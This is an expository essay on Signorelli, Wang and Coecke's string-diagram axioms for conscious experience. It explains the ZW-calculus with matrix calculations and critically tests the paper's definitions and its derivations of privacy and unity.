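# Signorelli, Wang and Coecke's string-diagram axioms for conscious experience

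## How to read the diagrams: processes, wires and rewriting rules

In *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics*, Signorelli, Wang and Coecke (2021) proposed axioms for conscious experience expressed as diagrams. They represent an experience as a diagram of nodes joined by wires, and a short list of rules determines which diagrams may replace which. From those rules they derived two familiar features of consciousness: one person cannot fully read another's experience, and a person's experience at a given moment is a single whole.

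Signorelli and colleagues wanted to describe what "consciousness itself is doing", whereas most scientific theories of consciousness describe what a brain does when someone has an experience. They were motivated by a gap in the available mathematics. Physics has equations for the vibration in the air when a tree falls, but the sound as a listener hears it has no formal language of its own. They looked for one in the mathematics of processes, which describes how things combine without specifying what they are made of, and so can apply to mental processes as easily as physical ones. This generality also limits what a successful diagram can prove, because the same notation fits many other subjects. Waseem (2024), in *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, lists electrical circuits, linguistics and game theory among the notation's uses.

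The notation came to consciousness research from quantum physics. In 2004 Coecke and Samson Abramsky introduced categorical quantum mechanics, a version of quantum theory that puts the composition of processes first and is written in diagrams. One teaching experiment that Waseem reports suggests the diagrams are easier to learn than the algebra they replace. Fifty-four British school students took a weekly online class for eight weeks and then sat questions from Oxford's postgraduate quantum physics exams, which over 80% of them passed.

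Signorelli and colleagues also acknowledge a grant from FQXi, the Foundational Questions Institute. FQXi's *Categorical Theories of Consciousness* project, led by Sean Tull of the Topos Institute with Wang, Coecke and Johannes Kleiner, aimed to restate the main scientific theories of consciousness in one diagrammatic language so that researchers could compare them. In their proposal for the project, Kleiner, Tull and colleagues named Signorelli as a collaborator, though not an investigator, and described an earlier model by Wang and Signorelli in which the mathematical map runs from the mental to the physical, the reverse of the better-known theories.

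### Wires and boxes

A process theory consists of types of system, processes that turn some systems into others, and a way of joining processes to form other processes in the theory. Mathematicians call this structure a symmetric monoidal category, and a string diagram is a drawing of it. Each wire stands for a type of system, such as a bit or a qubit, and each box stands for a process. Signorelli and colleagues read their diagrams from top to bottom, so inputs enter a box from above and outputs leave from below.

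Boxes combine in two ways. In sequence, the output of one box feeds the input of the next, provided the types match; the formula g ∘ f means "first f, then g". In parallel, two boxes sit side by side, and the formula is f ⊗ g. Written algebra needs a law to connect the two operations:

(g₁ ⊗ g₂) ∘ (f₁ ⊗ f₂) = (g₁ ∘ f₁) ⊗ (g₂ ∘ f₂)

The equation needs no proof in pictures because both sides give the same drawing, with f₁ above g₁ in one column and f₂ above g₂ in the next. In *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists*, Piedeleu and Zanasi (2023) compare the brackets in a formula to dotted frames drawn around parts of a picture, and erasing those frames gives the string diagram.

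A few special pieces recur throughout. A state has no input and stands for a system prepared in some way. An effect, or test, has no output. Plugging a state into an effect leaves no loose wires, and the result is a number. The identity is a bare wire, a process that does nothing. The swap exchanges two wires. A cap is a wire bent into an arch with both ends pointing down, so it has two outputs and no input. A cup is an upside-down cap. A wire that runs through a cap and then a cup can be pulled straight into an identity.

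In general, only connectedness matters. Two diagrams are equal if they contain the same boxes, wired in the same way, with the loose ends in the same order. Lengthening a wire or sliding a box along it changes nothing. Waseem quotes the underlying theorem that the laws of a symmetric monoidal category prove two formulas equal exactly when they give the same diagram.

A disconnected diagram behaves differently from a connected one. For example, an effect with a state drawn below it and no wire between them has one input and one output, but whatever goes in, the same state comes out, up to a numerical factor.

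### Logic gates as a small process theory

Signorelli and colleagues introduce the remaining concepts with Boolean circuits, the circuits of digital logic. These have one type of wire, the bit, and four generators, the basic processes from which all others are built: AND, OR, NOT, and FAN, which copies a bit onto two wires. In their example formula, (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ ¬(y ∧ z), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", y appears twice. The circuit has only one input wire for y, so the diagram needs a FAN to copy it.

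This bookkeeping matters because copying a process's result is not always equivalent to running the process twice. Bonchi and Cioffo (2026) give the example of a coin in *Completeness for Probabilistic Boolean Tapes*. Tossing it once and copying the result always gives two matching outcomes, but tossing two coins does not.

So far the generators are only shapes, and an interpretation gives them content. Here it assigns the values 0 and 1 to the wire and a truth table to each gate: AND gives 1 only for the input 11, OR gives 0 only for 00, NOT exchanges 0 and 1, and FAN sends 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. The interpretation is a functor, a map that preserves both kinds of composition, so the tables for the four gates determine the table of every circuit built from them.

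A rewriting rule is an equation between two diagrams with the same inputs and outputs. One rule in the paper is De Morgan's law, which equates an AND followed by a NOT with two NOTs feeding an OR. Checking the four combinations of true and false inputs is enough to verify it.

| Input bits | AND, then NOT | NOT on each wire, then OR |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, then 1 | 11, then 1 |
| 01 | 0, then 1 | 10, then 1 |
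| 10 | 0, then 1 | 01, then 1 |
| 11 | 1, then 0 | 00, then 0 |

The final bits match on every line, so we can use the rule inside any larger circuit without computing another table. In the example above, the rule turns (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ ¬(y ∧ z) into (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

A set of rules is sound for an interpretation if every equation that follows from the rules holds in that interpretation. De Morgan's law is sound for the usual truth tables. But if we read the AND symbol as "exactly one input is 1" and leave the other gates unchanged, the law fails for the input 01, because its left side gives 0 and its right side gives 1. Changing either the rules or the interpretation can break soundness.

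Conversely, the rules are complete if they can derive every equation that holds in the interpretation, so that any two circuits with the same truth table can be rewritten into each other. The paper's sample rules, De Morgan's law and a distributive law, are only illustrations and are not complete. Two NOTs in a row have the same truth table as a bare wire, but neither rule applies to them, because both sides of both rules contain an AND or an OR. Bonchi and Cioffo give a complete list of rules for circuits made of AND, NOT, a constant 1, copying and discarding. It contains the laws of Boolean algebra and laws for copying and discarding whole circuits.

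A calculus is universal if every process in the target has a diagram. This depends only on the generators, so a universal calculus can still lack the rules to prove some true equations. The ZX-calculus, the best-known diagram language of quantum computing, no longer has this gap for qubits. *Minimality of the Pure Qubit ZX Calculus* (2026) presents a complete set of rules for it, none of which can be removed without losing completeness.

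### The ZW-calculus and its matrices

The consciousness paper takes its generators from a related language, the ZW-calculus. Reading ZW diagrams requires a little linear algebra. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has two basic states, 0 and 1, and can also be in a sum of them weighted by complex numbers. Two qubits have four basic states (00, 01, 10 and 11), and n qubits have 2ⁿ. A process with n inputs and m outputs is a matrix with 2ᵐ rows and 2ⁿ columns, and its action on the basic states determines its action on every sum. Joining processes in sequence multiplies their matrices, while joining them in parallel gives the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by each entry of the other.

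The language grew out of the study of entanglement, in which several qubits share a state that can't be described one qubit at a time. Hadzihasanovic (2015), in *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation for Qubit Entanglement*, built it around two such states of three qubits, written here without their scale factors. If three parties hold one qubit each, any two of them stay entangled in the GHZ state, 000 + 111, only if the third cooperates, whereas in the W state, 001 + 010 + 100, they stay entangled whatever the third does.

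The table shows how each piece acts, with rows and columns in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. "Zero" means the number zero, not the basic state 0, so the term vanishes.

| Piece | Action on basic states | Matrix, row by row |
|---|---|---|
| White node with parameter r, one input, one output | 0 → 0; 1 → r·1 | (1 0), (0 r) |
| White node with parameter r, any number of wires | 0…0 → 0…0; 1…1 → r·1…1; anything else → zero | 1 and r in two opposite corners, zeros elsewhere |
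| Black triangle, one input, two outputs | 0 → 00; 1 → 01 + 10 | (1 0), (0 1), (0 1), (0 0) |
| Crossing | 00 → 00; 01 → 10; 10 → 01; 11 → −11 | first row: 1 in column 1; second row: 1 in column 3; third row: 1 in column 2; last row: −1 in column 4; zeros elsewhere |
| Swap | as the crossing, but 11 → 11 | as the crossing, with +1 in the last place |
| Cap | no input → 00 + 11 | (1), (0), (0), (1) |
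| Cup | 00 → 1; 11 → 1; 01 and 10 → zero | (1 0 0 1) |

Checking the rule about bent wires is a good first calculation. Placing a qubit in the basic state x next to a cap gives x00 + x11. A cup on the first two wires keeps only the term in which they agree, leaving x on the third wire, so the bent wire acts as an identity.

A white node with r = 1, no inputs and three outputs is the GHZ state. The black triangle can also have more than two outputs, in which case it sends 1 to the sum of all strings that contain exactly one 1. With three outputs, that sum is the W state. The parameter r can be a complex number or an element of any other commutative ring, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. *Graphical Calculi and their Conjecture Synthesis* (2020) notes that the rules stay sound and complete for any such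 ring.

The white node is the piece that copies. With r = 1, one input and two outputs, it sends 0 to 00 and 1 to 11, as FAN does. The black triangle also has one input and two outputs, but it sends 1 to 01 + 10, a sum of two terms, each with a 1 on only one output.

The crossing looks like a swap but differs from it by a single minus sign. Two crossings in a row cancel, just as two swaps do. Hadzihasanovic points out that a wire that crosses itself equals a white node with parameter −1, not a plain wire. Any box can slide through a swap, but only processes that preserve whether the number of 1s is odd or even can slide freely through a crossing. Suppose a NOT, which changes this, acts on the first of two wires with the input 01. Applying the NOT first gives 11, which the crossing turns into −11. Applying the crossing first gives 10, and a NOT on the same wire, now in second place, gives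 +11.

Hadzihasanovic's 2015 paper uses different conventions. Its diagrams run from bottom to top, so the cup is the piece with two outputs. (Turning a diagram over without changing the reading direction transposes its matrix.) The white node has no free parameter and always carries the sign −1. The black nodes have no fixed division into inputs and outputs, and a black node with three legs is the W state. If one leg is bent round to serve as an input, the node sends 0 to 01 + 10 and 1 to 00. The later triangle is therefore this node with a NOT on its input.

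Hadzihasanovic proved the 2015 version complete for qubits with whole-number weights. The version with a free parameter, presented in *Two complete axiomatisations of pure-state qubit quantum computing* (Hadzihasanovic, Ng and Wang, 2018), is complete for qubits with complex weights. Ng and Wang had already used that completeness in *A universal completion of the ZX-calculus* (2017) to prove the same result for the ZX-calculus, by translating diagrams between the two languages.

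Signorelli and colleagues use only a fragment of the ZW-calculus and rename its parts. The white node becomes the qualitative process, the black triangle the subjective process, and the crossing the distinction process. They do not claim that the calculus is complete for consciousness, since that would mean there is nothing more to consciousness than to a qubit. They also leave open the full map between actual experiences and diagrams, which would correspond to the truth tables in the Boolean example. The fragment does keep the calculus's matrices, which can be used to test a proposed equation. Because the ZW rules are sound, no derivation from them can equate two diagrams whose matrices differ.

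## How the paper turns features of experience into axioms

Signorelli and colleagues first pair four features of experience with pieces of a diagram, called generators, in Definitions 2 to 5. (Definition 1 only states when two diagrams count as equal.) They then give six postulates that fix how the generators combine. They treat the definitions as provisional because, in their view, a generator models nothing until rules relate it to the other generators. They do not test those rules numerically, so the numerical checks below, which use the ZW matrices already given, are not from the paper.

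### The starting hypothesis

Signorelli and colleagues assume that the structure of a process theory already reflects the structure of experience, whereas theories in physics usually begin with a phenomenon and map it into a mathematical structure. In their example, one process following another might correspond to how a person lives through one moment after another. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology (the study of experience as it appears to the person having it), called this internal time-consciousness. If the assumption holds, physical theories would become maps from physical phenomena into the structure of our experience. Signorelli and colleagues admit that aligning this idea with Husserl's work and later phenomenology needs much more effort.

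A second motive comes from process philosophy, which takes change rather than enduring things as basic. Wang (2018), in *Completeness of the ZX-calculus*, had already defended process theories on these grounds and compared them with Madhyamaka, a Buddhist school which holds that things have no essence of their own because they arise in dependence on one another. Similarly, the generators in the consciousness paper get their meaning from their relations.

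Under this hypothesis, even the bare notation describes experience. A wire is a minimal experience with nothing distinguished in it. A process transforms experiences and is itself an experience, so exchanging two wires also counts as an experience. Caps and cups pair an experience with its opposite, as "above" pairs with "below". However, Signorelli, Wang and Coecke make every wire its own opposite for simplicity, so the calculus can no longer express that contrast.

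Signorelli, Wang and Coecke do not supply the map from experiences to diagrams. They name its source **CExp**, the hypothetical category of conscious experiences, but do not say what it contains. Nobody can therefore look up the diagram for tasting coffee and check whether the axioms hold for it. We can judge an axiom only by the informal reason offered for it and by its consistency with the rest of the calculus.

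### Unity as connection

An experience seems to be one whole, whether it contains one thing or many and whether it flows continuously or comes in separate moments. Definition 2 turns this unity into a property of diagrams, where a process has unity if it cannot be written as a disconnected diagram.

The paper takes quantum entanglement as its model. Caps and cups can convert a sequence into a side-by-side arrangement. To rewrite "first f, then g", we place f beside an upside-down g, join their outputs with a cup, and use a cap to bend the remaining end of g down into an output. The paper describes this as f happening at the same time as the "inverse" of g. Here "inverse" means only that g is upside down. For example, flipping diag(1,2), the matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, leaves it unchanged, but undoing it requires diag(1,½).

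The basic examples of unity are the cap, cup, swap and identity. The swap is an awkward example because its two wires never touch. It is unified only in the algebraic sense that no pair of one-wire matrices, placed side by side, gives its matrix. Definition 2 does not specify whether unity means this or connected wires. It also makes unity depend on everything a diagram can turn into, so a diagram that looks connected may still not count as unified.

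### Quality and the white node

Red looks different from green, and no measurement seems to capture the difference. Signorelli and colleagues use associativity, the law (a ⋆ b) ⋆ c = a ⋆ (b ⋆ c), to give this qualitative side of experience a formal counterpart. The formula restricts the operation ⋆, but the corresponding diagram equates two ways of joining three wires into one, which look alike even before anyone has chosen an operation or any values. Definition 3 generalises from this case, so that a process has quality if it contains relationships that are trivial as topology but not as formulas. Under this definition, quantity is a very precise kind of quality.

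The argument conflates two meanings of "qualitative". Associativity is qualitative in the sense that it mentions no particular numbers, but this gives no reason to connect it with qualities of experience such as the look of red, since ordinary addition is associative too. Definition 3 also doesn't single out the white node, because the black triangle obeys an associative law as well.

The white node has more structure than associativity alone. It contains a monoid, which is an associative process that merges two wires into one, together with a unit, a state that leaves the other input unchanged when merged with it. With r = 1, merging sends 00 to 0, 11 to 1, and both 01 and 10 to zero, and the unit is 0 + 1. Turning these pieces upside down gives a comonoid, which copies a wire and has an effect that discards a copy. Two further laws make the whole a special Frobenius algebra:

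- The Frobenius law: merging two wires and copying the result equals copying one of the wires first and then merging one copy with the other wire.
- The special law: copying a wire and merging the copies gives back the bare wire.

Coecke and Kissinger (2010) showed in *The compositional structure of multipartite quantum entanglement* that if the order of the wires doesn't matter either, every connected diagram built from these pieces reduces to a single node with the same inputs and outputs. That node is the qualitative process, and its parameter r stands for whatever quantity a quality may have.

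Postulate 1 is the fusion rule for qualities: connected white nodes with parameters r and s become one white node with parameter rs. For example, diag(1,2) followed by diag(1,3) sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 6·1, so it equals diag(1,6). Qualities 1 and 6, or 3 followed by 2, would have given the same result, so a fused experience preserves no record of its ingredients or their order. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke do not identify anything in an actual experience that r measures.

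### The subject and the black triangle

Following the philosopher John Searle, Signorelli and colleagues hold that an experience exists only if somebody has it. A rock appears to have no experiences. A perceived thing must cross a boundary to become part of somebody's experience, and they call this crossing conscious access. They "tentatively" represent the subject with the black triangle.

By Postulate 2, connected triangles fuse into a larger triangle. Feeding the second output of one triangle into another turns 1 into 01 + 10 and then into 001 + 010 + 100, the same result as a triangle with three outputs. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke call this postulate almost tautological, since they build the larger triangles out of smaller ones.

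Definition 4 joins quality and subject in a bialgebra, which pairs a monoid with a comonoid so that merging and splitting can be done in either order. The white node supplies the monoid and the black triangle the comonoid. Each also forms a special Frobenius algebra.

Signorelli, Wang and Coecke compare this pair with the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, and access consciousness, which is the availability of its content for further thought. The white node stands for phenomenal consciousness and its unity, and the black triangle stands for access consciousness. The triangle suits access fairly well because it passes what it receives to several outputs, where other mental operations could use it. It suits the idea of a subject less well. An experience is always like something for someone, so a subject seems to belong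 at least as much on the phenomenal side.

To support having two generators, Signorelli and colleagues also cite work suggesting that phenomenal and access consciousness have different brain signatures. Later they argue that the two kinds of consciousness depend on each other, and that this may explain why experiments have not entirely separated them. If the model fits both different brain signatures and a failure to separate them fully, neither result tests it.

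### Experience as a combination

Under Postulate 3, a conscious experience is a composition of qualitative and subjective processes that generates a new diagram. The paper illustrates this postulate with two rules from the ZW-calculus.

The first is the copy rule, which Signorelli, Wang and Coecke call "experience 1". A white node with parameter r above a triangle equals a triangle with a white node r on each output. On the left side, input 1 becomes r·1 and then r·(01 + 10). On the right, it becomes 01 + 10, and each term is then multiplied by r once, because only one of its wires carries a 1. Both sides send 0 to 00. They conclude that a subject copies a quality in order to experience it.

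The triangle copies only the parameter, while the white node copies only the state. On input 1, putting r on the white node's input multiplies the result by r, but putting r on both outputs multiplies it by r². So a reader who takes "copying a quality" to mean what FAN does to a bit will misread the rule.

The second rule, "experience 2", is the bialgebra law. On one side, a white node with parameter r merges two wires and a triangle splits the result. On the other side, each input first passes through its own triangle. The two middle wires then change places, and two white nodes, each with parameter r, merge the wires in pairs. On input 11 the first side gives r·1 and then r·(01 + 10). The second side starts with four terms:

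| After the two triangles | After exchanging the middle wires | After the two white nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 01 01 | 00 11 | r·01 |
| 01 10 | 01 10 | zero |
| 10 01 | 10 01 | zero |
| 10 10 | 11 00 | r·10 |

The sum is again r·(01 + 10), so the law holds. It also holds for the other three inputs, because 00 gives 00 on both sides, and 01 and 10 give zero. Using the signed crossing for the middle wires would not change the result, since neither surviving term has a 1 on both of those wires.

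A textbook bialgebra must satisfy three more laws about units and discarding, and one of them fails here. Splitting the white unit, 0 + 1, should give two white units side by side, which is 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, but the triangle gives only 00 + 01 + 10. Hadzihasanovic made the related point in 2015 that the white and black pieces do not, strictly speaking, form a Hopf algebra (a bialgebra with one extra process). "Bialgebra" in Definition 4 therefore has to be read more loosely than usual, though both of the paper's illustrations still hold.

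Another rule joins quality and subject but splits the diagram into two unconnected pieces. If both outputs of a triangle feed a white merging node, the state 0 becomes 00 and then 0, while the state 1 becomes 01 + 10 and then the zero vector. An effect that tests for 0, followed by a new state 0 with no wire between them, gives the same matrix. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke interpret the pieces as a subjective effect, perhaps a voluntary action, and a subjective state. The composite is an experience by Postulate 3, but it has no unity by Definition 2.

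### Distinction, boundary and perception

Experience also contains divisions between self and object, inside and outside, and one thing and another. Signorelli and colleagues hold that quality distinguishes one experience from another, while access distinguishes the contents within an experience. In Definition 5, they make distinction a "primary generator" and represent it by the signed crossing.

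The crossing is primary only for convenience. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke acknowledge that it can be built from white and black nodes alone, and Hadzihasanovic's 2015 paper gives a procedure for removing every crossing from a diagram. This fits the claim that distinctions arise from quality and subjectivity, but it means the calculus has fewer independent generators than it lists.

Under Postulate 4, which gives the crossing its role, qualitative processes cross a distinction and subjective processes do not. The first claim can be checked for a white node with one input and one output. With r = 2 on the first wire and the input 11, applying the node first gives 2·11, which the crossing turns into −2·11. Applying the crossing first gives −11, which the node, now on the wire's new position, turns into −2·11. The two orders also agree on the other inputs. The paper's argument for privacy depends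 on the second claim.

Under Postulate 5, a distinction generates a boundary between external and internal experience. Swapping the crossing's left and right sides doesn't change its matrix, so the labels "external" and "internal" come from the interpretation. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke suggest that a boundary together with subjective processes could represent a conscious agent, an idea they take from Donald Hoffman and Chetan Prakash. Such an agent would have only the potential for experience, because Postulate 3 also requires quality.

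Under Postulate 6, conscious perception is a composition of qualitative, subjective and distinction processes, along with whatever the rewriting rules turn that composition into. In the paper's example, the result is the "perception of r". Signorelli and colleagues call the division between an objective and a subjective world illusory because the processes outside the boundary are also qualitative and subjective. In their model, the act of perceiving produces this division.

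### Is the subjective process a special Frobenius algebra?

Definition 4 requires both processes to form special Frobenius algebras. The white node does, since merging the two copies of a basic state returns that state. For the black triangle, the authors obtain a merging process by turning the triangle upside down with ordinary caps and cups. This transposes its matrix, so the flipped triangle sends 00 to 0, both 01 and 10 to 1, and 11 to zero. Splitting a wire and merging it again then gives:

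0 → 00 → 0

1 → 01 + 10 → 1 + 1 = 2·1

The result is diag(1,2), not the identity, so the special law fails. The Frobenius law also fails, because its two sides differ on input 11. Merging first gives zero, while splitting the second wire first gives 101 + 110, and then merging the first two wires gives 11.

The W state does produce a Frobenius algebra, but with a different way of merging. Coecke and Kissinger's version amounts to the flipped triangle with a NOT on each of its three wires, so it sends 11 to 1, both 01 and 10 to 0, and 00 to the zero vector. Splitting and then merging sends 0 to the zero vector and 1 to twice the state 0. The resulting diagram is disconnected, with an effect that tests for 1 beside a state 0. Coecke and Kissinger named such algebras "anti-special" because a loop in them disconnects the diagram, whereas a loop in a special algebra disappears.

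Choosing a different merging process would not fix the definition. Coecke and Kissinger proved that every special commutative Frobenius algebra on a qubit comes from a state that reversible operations on the separate qubits can turn into the GHZ state. The triangle corresponds in the same way to the W state, which no such operations can turn into the GHZ state.

*The algebra of entanglement and the geometry of composition* (Hadzihasanovic, 2017) describes how the triangle and its flipped version form a bialgebra, provided that the middle wires use the signed crossing. On input 11, merging and then splitting gives zero, and splitting first gives the terms 11 and −11, which cancel. With an ordinary swap the two terms would add up to 2·11, so the algebra of the subjective process depends on the minus sign in the distinction process.

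None of the six postulates uses the special law for the triangle, so that clause could be deleted from Definition 4. Adding the law as a rule would make the calculus inconsistent with having different parameter values. Hadzihasanovic uses the triangle and its flipped version to add parameters. With r on one branch and s on the other, 1 becomes (r + s)·1. Bare branches have r = s = 1, which gives the 2 in diag(1,2). If splitting and merging had to give back the bare wire, 2 would equal 1, and subtracting 1 from both sides would make 1 equal 0. Every parameter would then be 0, so the calculus could no longer represent different values of a quality.

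## How privacy and unity are derived, and whether the derivations hold

Signorelli and colleagues state privacy as a numbered proposition with a short proof, and they address unity through a discussion and a worked diagram. Readers can use the matrices to check both, by working out which processes can move past a crossing (for privacy) and which diagrams split into separate pieces (for unity).

### The argument for privacy

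According to Proposition 1, nobody can fully perceive, access or read the subjective experience of someone else. The proof has three premises:

1. Conscious perception contains qualitative, subjective and distinction processes (Postulates 3 and 6).
2. A distinction process sets up a boundary between external and internal experience (Postulate 5).
3. Qualitative processes cross that boundary and subjective processes do not (Postulate 4).

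Suppose Ben watches Ana, who is in pain. Ana's experience combines a quality with a subject, and it lies outside Ben's boundary because another subject is always external to the observer. The quality can cross the boundary into Ben's perception, but Ana's subjective process stays outside. Ben therefore perceives something of the pain without having it as Ana does.

The argument also needs a premise that the proof leaves out: that reading an experience fully would require its subjective process to move to the person reading it. Proposition 1 does not exclude that Ben might come to know Ana's pain by having an exactly similar pain, with a subjective process of his own. Nothing would then have to move from Ana to Ben.

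The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is already close to the conclusion. Signorelli and colleagues explain that they chose these rules from the ZW-calculus because the rules make sense for a theory of consciousness, and they give privacy as an example. If privacy helped them choose the rules, deriving privacy from those rules is weak evidence that the rules are right. It would still be interesting if rules written for qubits contained such a pattern, so the next step is to check whether they do.

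Signorelli and colleagues qualify the result immediately after the proof. By their equation 10, a subjective process with two outputs does get across a distinction if one crossing becomes two. They take this to mean that we can access someone else's experience, for example through what the person tells us, but only by adding distinctions that the original experience did not contain. They therefore prefer the neuroscientist Francisco Varela's description of subjective experience as personal and perhaps not really private.

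### Which processes slide past a crossing

Premise 3 can be tested with two wires, the first carrying a process and the second bare. One can apply the process and then take all its outputs across the bare wire, or cross the two wires and then apply the process in its new position. The process slides through the crossing if both orders give the same matrix. The check of Postulate 4 showed that a white node with one input and one output passes this test.

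The black triangle passes too. On the input 11, the two orders give:

Crossing first: 11 → −11 → −(101 + 110)

Triangle first: 11 → 011 + 101 → −(101 + 110)

In the second line, the bare wire crosses both outputs of the triangle. Each term has a 1 on only one of those outputs, so it picks up one minus sign. Equation 10 describes this pattern, with one crossing on one side and two on the other. Hadzihasanovic also lists the triangle and its flipped version among the processes that slide freely through the crossing.

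The white node with two outputs fails because, with r = 1, it copies 1 as 11. The bare wire then meets two 1s, and the two minus signs cancel. The table gives the results for the input 11, with r = 1 for every white node that has more than one output. The last row is the black node from Hadzihasanovic's 2015 paper, which sends 0 to 01 + 10 and 1 to 00.

| Process on the first wire | Crossing first | Process first | Slides through? |
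|---|---|---|---|
| White node r, one output | −r·11 | −r·11 | Yes |
| White node, two outputs | −111 | +111 | No |
| White node, three outputs | −1111 | −1111 | Yes |
| Black triangle, two outputs | −(101 + 110) | −(101 + 110) | Yes |
| 2015 black node, two outputs | −100 | +100 | Only with a correction |

In the rows marked "yes", the two orders agree on the other three inputs as well.

Whether a process slides through depends on its parity. A process is even if it preserves whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and odd if it always reverses this. Even processes slide through. The triangle is even because it leaves the number of 1s unchanged. The white node with two outputs is neither even nor odd, because it turns no 1s into none but one 1 into two. Its error appears only when both wires carry a 1, so adjusting each wire separately cannot repair it.

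The 2015 black node is odd, and its error is easier to fix. The two orders differ by a minus sign whenever the bare wire carries a 1, so a white node with parameter −1 on that wire makes them equal. De Felice, Hadzihasanovic and Ng (2018), in *A diagrammatic calculus of fermionic quantum circuits*, give the general rule for their diagrams. A diagram with an even number of black nodes slides past a wire without changing it, and one with an odd number leaves a self-crossing on the wire, which is equivalent to that white node. The triangle fits the rule because it consists of two such black nodes, one with three wires and one acting as a NOT. *Compositionality of planar perfect matchings* (2023) also makes the correction depend on the number of black nodes in the diagram.

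De Felice and colleagues were describing fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. In their language, 0 is an empty place and 1 an occupied one, and the minus sign comes from exchanging two fermions. Physical operations on fermions must be even or odd, so the language has white nodes with two or four wires but none with three. *Graphical Calculus for Fermionic Tensors* (2025) also leaves the three-wire white node undefined. So when every process must respect the crossing, the node that copies a quality must be excluded and the branching black node can remain, which is the opposite of what Postulate 4 would lead one to expect.

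### Whether premise 3 survives

The answer depends on which black node is the subjective process. Signorelli and colleagues write that their triangle with one input and one output is the identity. That fits the triangle in the table, but the 2015 node with one input and one output is a NOT.

Equation 10 and premise 3 are not both true under either reading of the subjective process. If the process is the triangle, it crosses the boundary, so equation 10 holds and premise 3 fails. If it is the 2015 node, premise 3 has some support, because the node can't cross without leaving a mark on the other wire. But equation 10 would then be false, because it has two crossings and no such mark, as Signorelli, Wang and Coecke describe it.

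One could read premise 3 more weakly, as denying only that a single distinction is enough for a subjective process to cross. This reading agrees with equation 10. But anything with two outputs needs two crossings, because two wires have to get past. A quality with two outputs would also need two, and would still come out with the wrong sign. On this reading, Postulate 4 compares a quality on one wire with a subject on two, so the difference comes from the number of wires and not from subjectivity.

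The boundary also depends on the theorist having already decided that two wires meet at a distinction, and so drawing a crossing there. The calculus keeps the ordinary swap, which Signorelli, Wang and Coecke count as an experience too, and every process slides through a swap, so a swap doesn't shut an experience in.

Signorelli and colleagues also claim that hearing about an experience adds distinctions to it. By Definition 1, two diagrams are equal if the rules turn one into the other. The two sides of equation 10 also have the same matrix. Yet the paper treats each rewriting as a new instance of experience. If equal diagrams stand for the same experience, the second crossing is a feature of the drawing and Ben's access has changed nothing. If they stand for different experiences, the theory needs further structure to record the steps of a derivation, which the calculus as presented lacks.

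Equation 10, read with the triangle, is the only part of the privacy result that holds. It correctly describes how one branching process passes a crossing, but extending it to other minds depends on the interpretation.

### Unity as the starting point

Signorelli, Wang and Khan (2021), in *A Compositional Model of Consciousness Based on Consciousness-Only*, explain phenomenal unity with an example. Someone who sees a colour and hears a noise experiences both as aspects of one conscious experience. A theory that begins with separate bits of experience has to explain how they combine into such a whole, which is what philosophers call the combination problem.

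Signorelli and colleagues hold that this problem no longer exists in their model. Unity comes "by default", because the generators are unified and joining them preserves that unity. A decomposition problem remains, which is to explain how an existing whole comes to have distinguishable contents. They follow Searle in treating a perception as a modification of an existing conscious field, whereas other accounts build it from parts.

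Signorelli, Wang and Coecke illustrate this with a larger circuit of white nodes, triangles and crossings. As they simplify and rewrite it with the rules, a new distinction process appears. The whole circuit stands for the total field of experience, and the new crossing stands for some content becoming separate within it. They do not connect the circuit with any particular act of perception, and they say the translation into a given person's experience is still missing.

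Two crossings in a row cancel, so adding a pair to any two neighbouring wires does not change the matrix. Hadzihasanovic's procedure can also remove every crossing, including those that appear during a derivation. The number of distinctions therefore depends on how a process is drawn, and two correct drawings of the same process can give different numbers of contents for the experience.

### When a connected diagram comes apart

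Definition 2 gives unity to a process that has no disconnected diagram. For two qubits this is easy to test. A state made of two separate qubits has the form

(a·0 + b·1)(c·0 + d·1) = ac·00 + ad·01 + bc·10 + bd·11

Separating the cap, 00 + 11, into two states a0 + b1 and c0 + d1 would require ac = bd = 1 and ad = bc = 0. No complex numbers satisfy these equations, because the first two make abcd equal to 1 and the last two make it 0. The cap therefore has unity, while the state 00 does not because it separates into two copies of the state 0.

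A white node with no inputs and two outputs gives 00 + r·11. With r = 1 this is the cap, but with r = 0 it is 00, which lacks unity even though only the parameter in the drawing has changed. The white node with one input and one output also lacks unity at r = 0. Its matrix is then diag(1,0), which amounts to testing whether the input is 0 and then preparing a new 0, with no wire needed between the two steps. A single generator can therefore lack unity, even though unity was supposed to come with the generators.

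A combination of quality and subject can also lack unity without any special choice of parameter. In Equation 9, discussed under Postulate 3, a triangle with both outputs joined to a white merging node splits into an effect and a state, so it counts as an experience but has no unity. This happens for every value of r, because r only multiplies a term in which every wire carries a 1, and the triangle never puts a 1 on both outputs. The composite therefore also retains no information about its quality.

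Signorelli and colleagues describe this rule as decoupling the two generators, so they were aware of the split. The same split occurs whenever two wires run from the same triangle to the same white node. Both wires can only carry 0, and the white node then forces all its other wires to 0 as well. The matrices therefore let us replace the white node and the two wires with a separate state 0, or test for 0, on each of those other wires. Hadzihasanovic routinely uses a rule of this kind to simplify diagrams in the 2015 completeness proof. If one wire connects a subject and a quality, adding a second disconnects them, which is odd for a model of unity through connection.

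A diagram's standard form also doesn't reliably show whether a process has unity. Hadzihasanovic proved completeness by rewriting every diagram into a normal form, in which a single black node has one branch for each term of the state. The state 00 + 01 + 10 + 11 equals (0 + 1)(0 + 1), so it is two separate qubits, but its normal form is one connected diagram with four branches. Hadzihasanovic acknowledged that this form does not show separable states as disconnected diagrams. To find out whether a process has unity, one has to work out its matrix and try to factor it.

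A small change to Postulate 3 would repair the definitions. It could require the combination of quality and subject to have no disconnected diagram. Every experience would then be unified, but only because the postulate requires it, so the unity of experience would not be derived from the rules.

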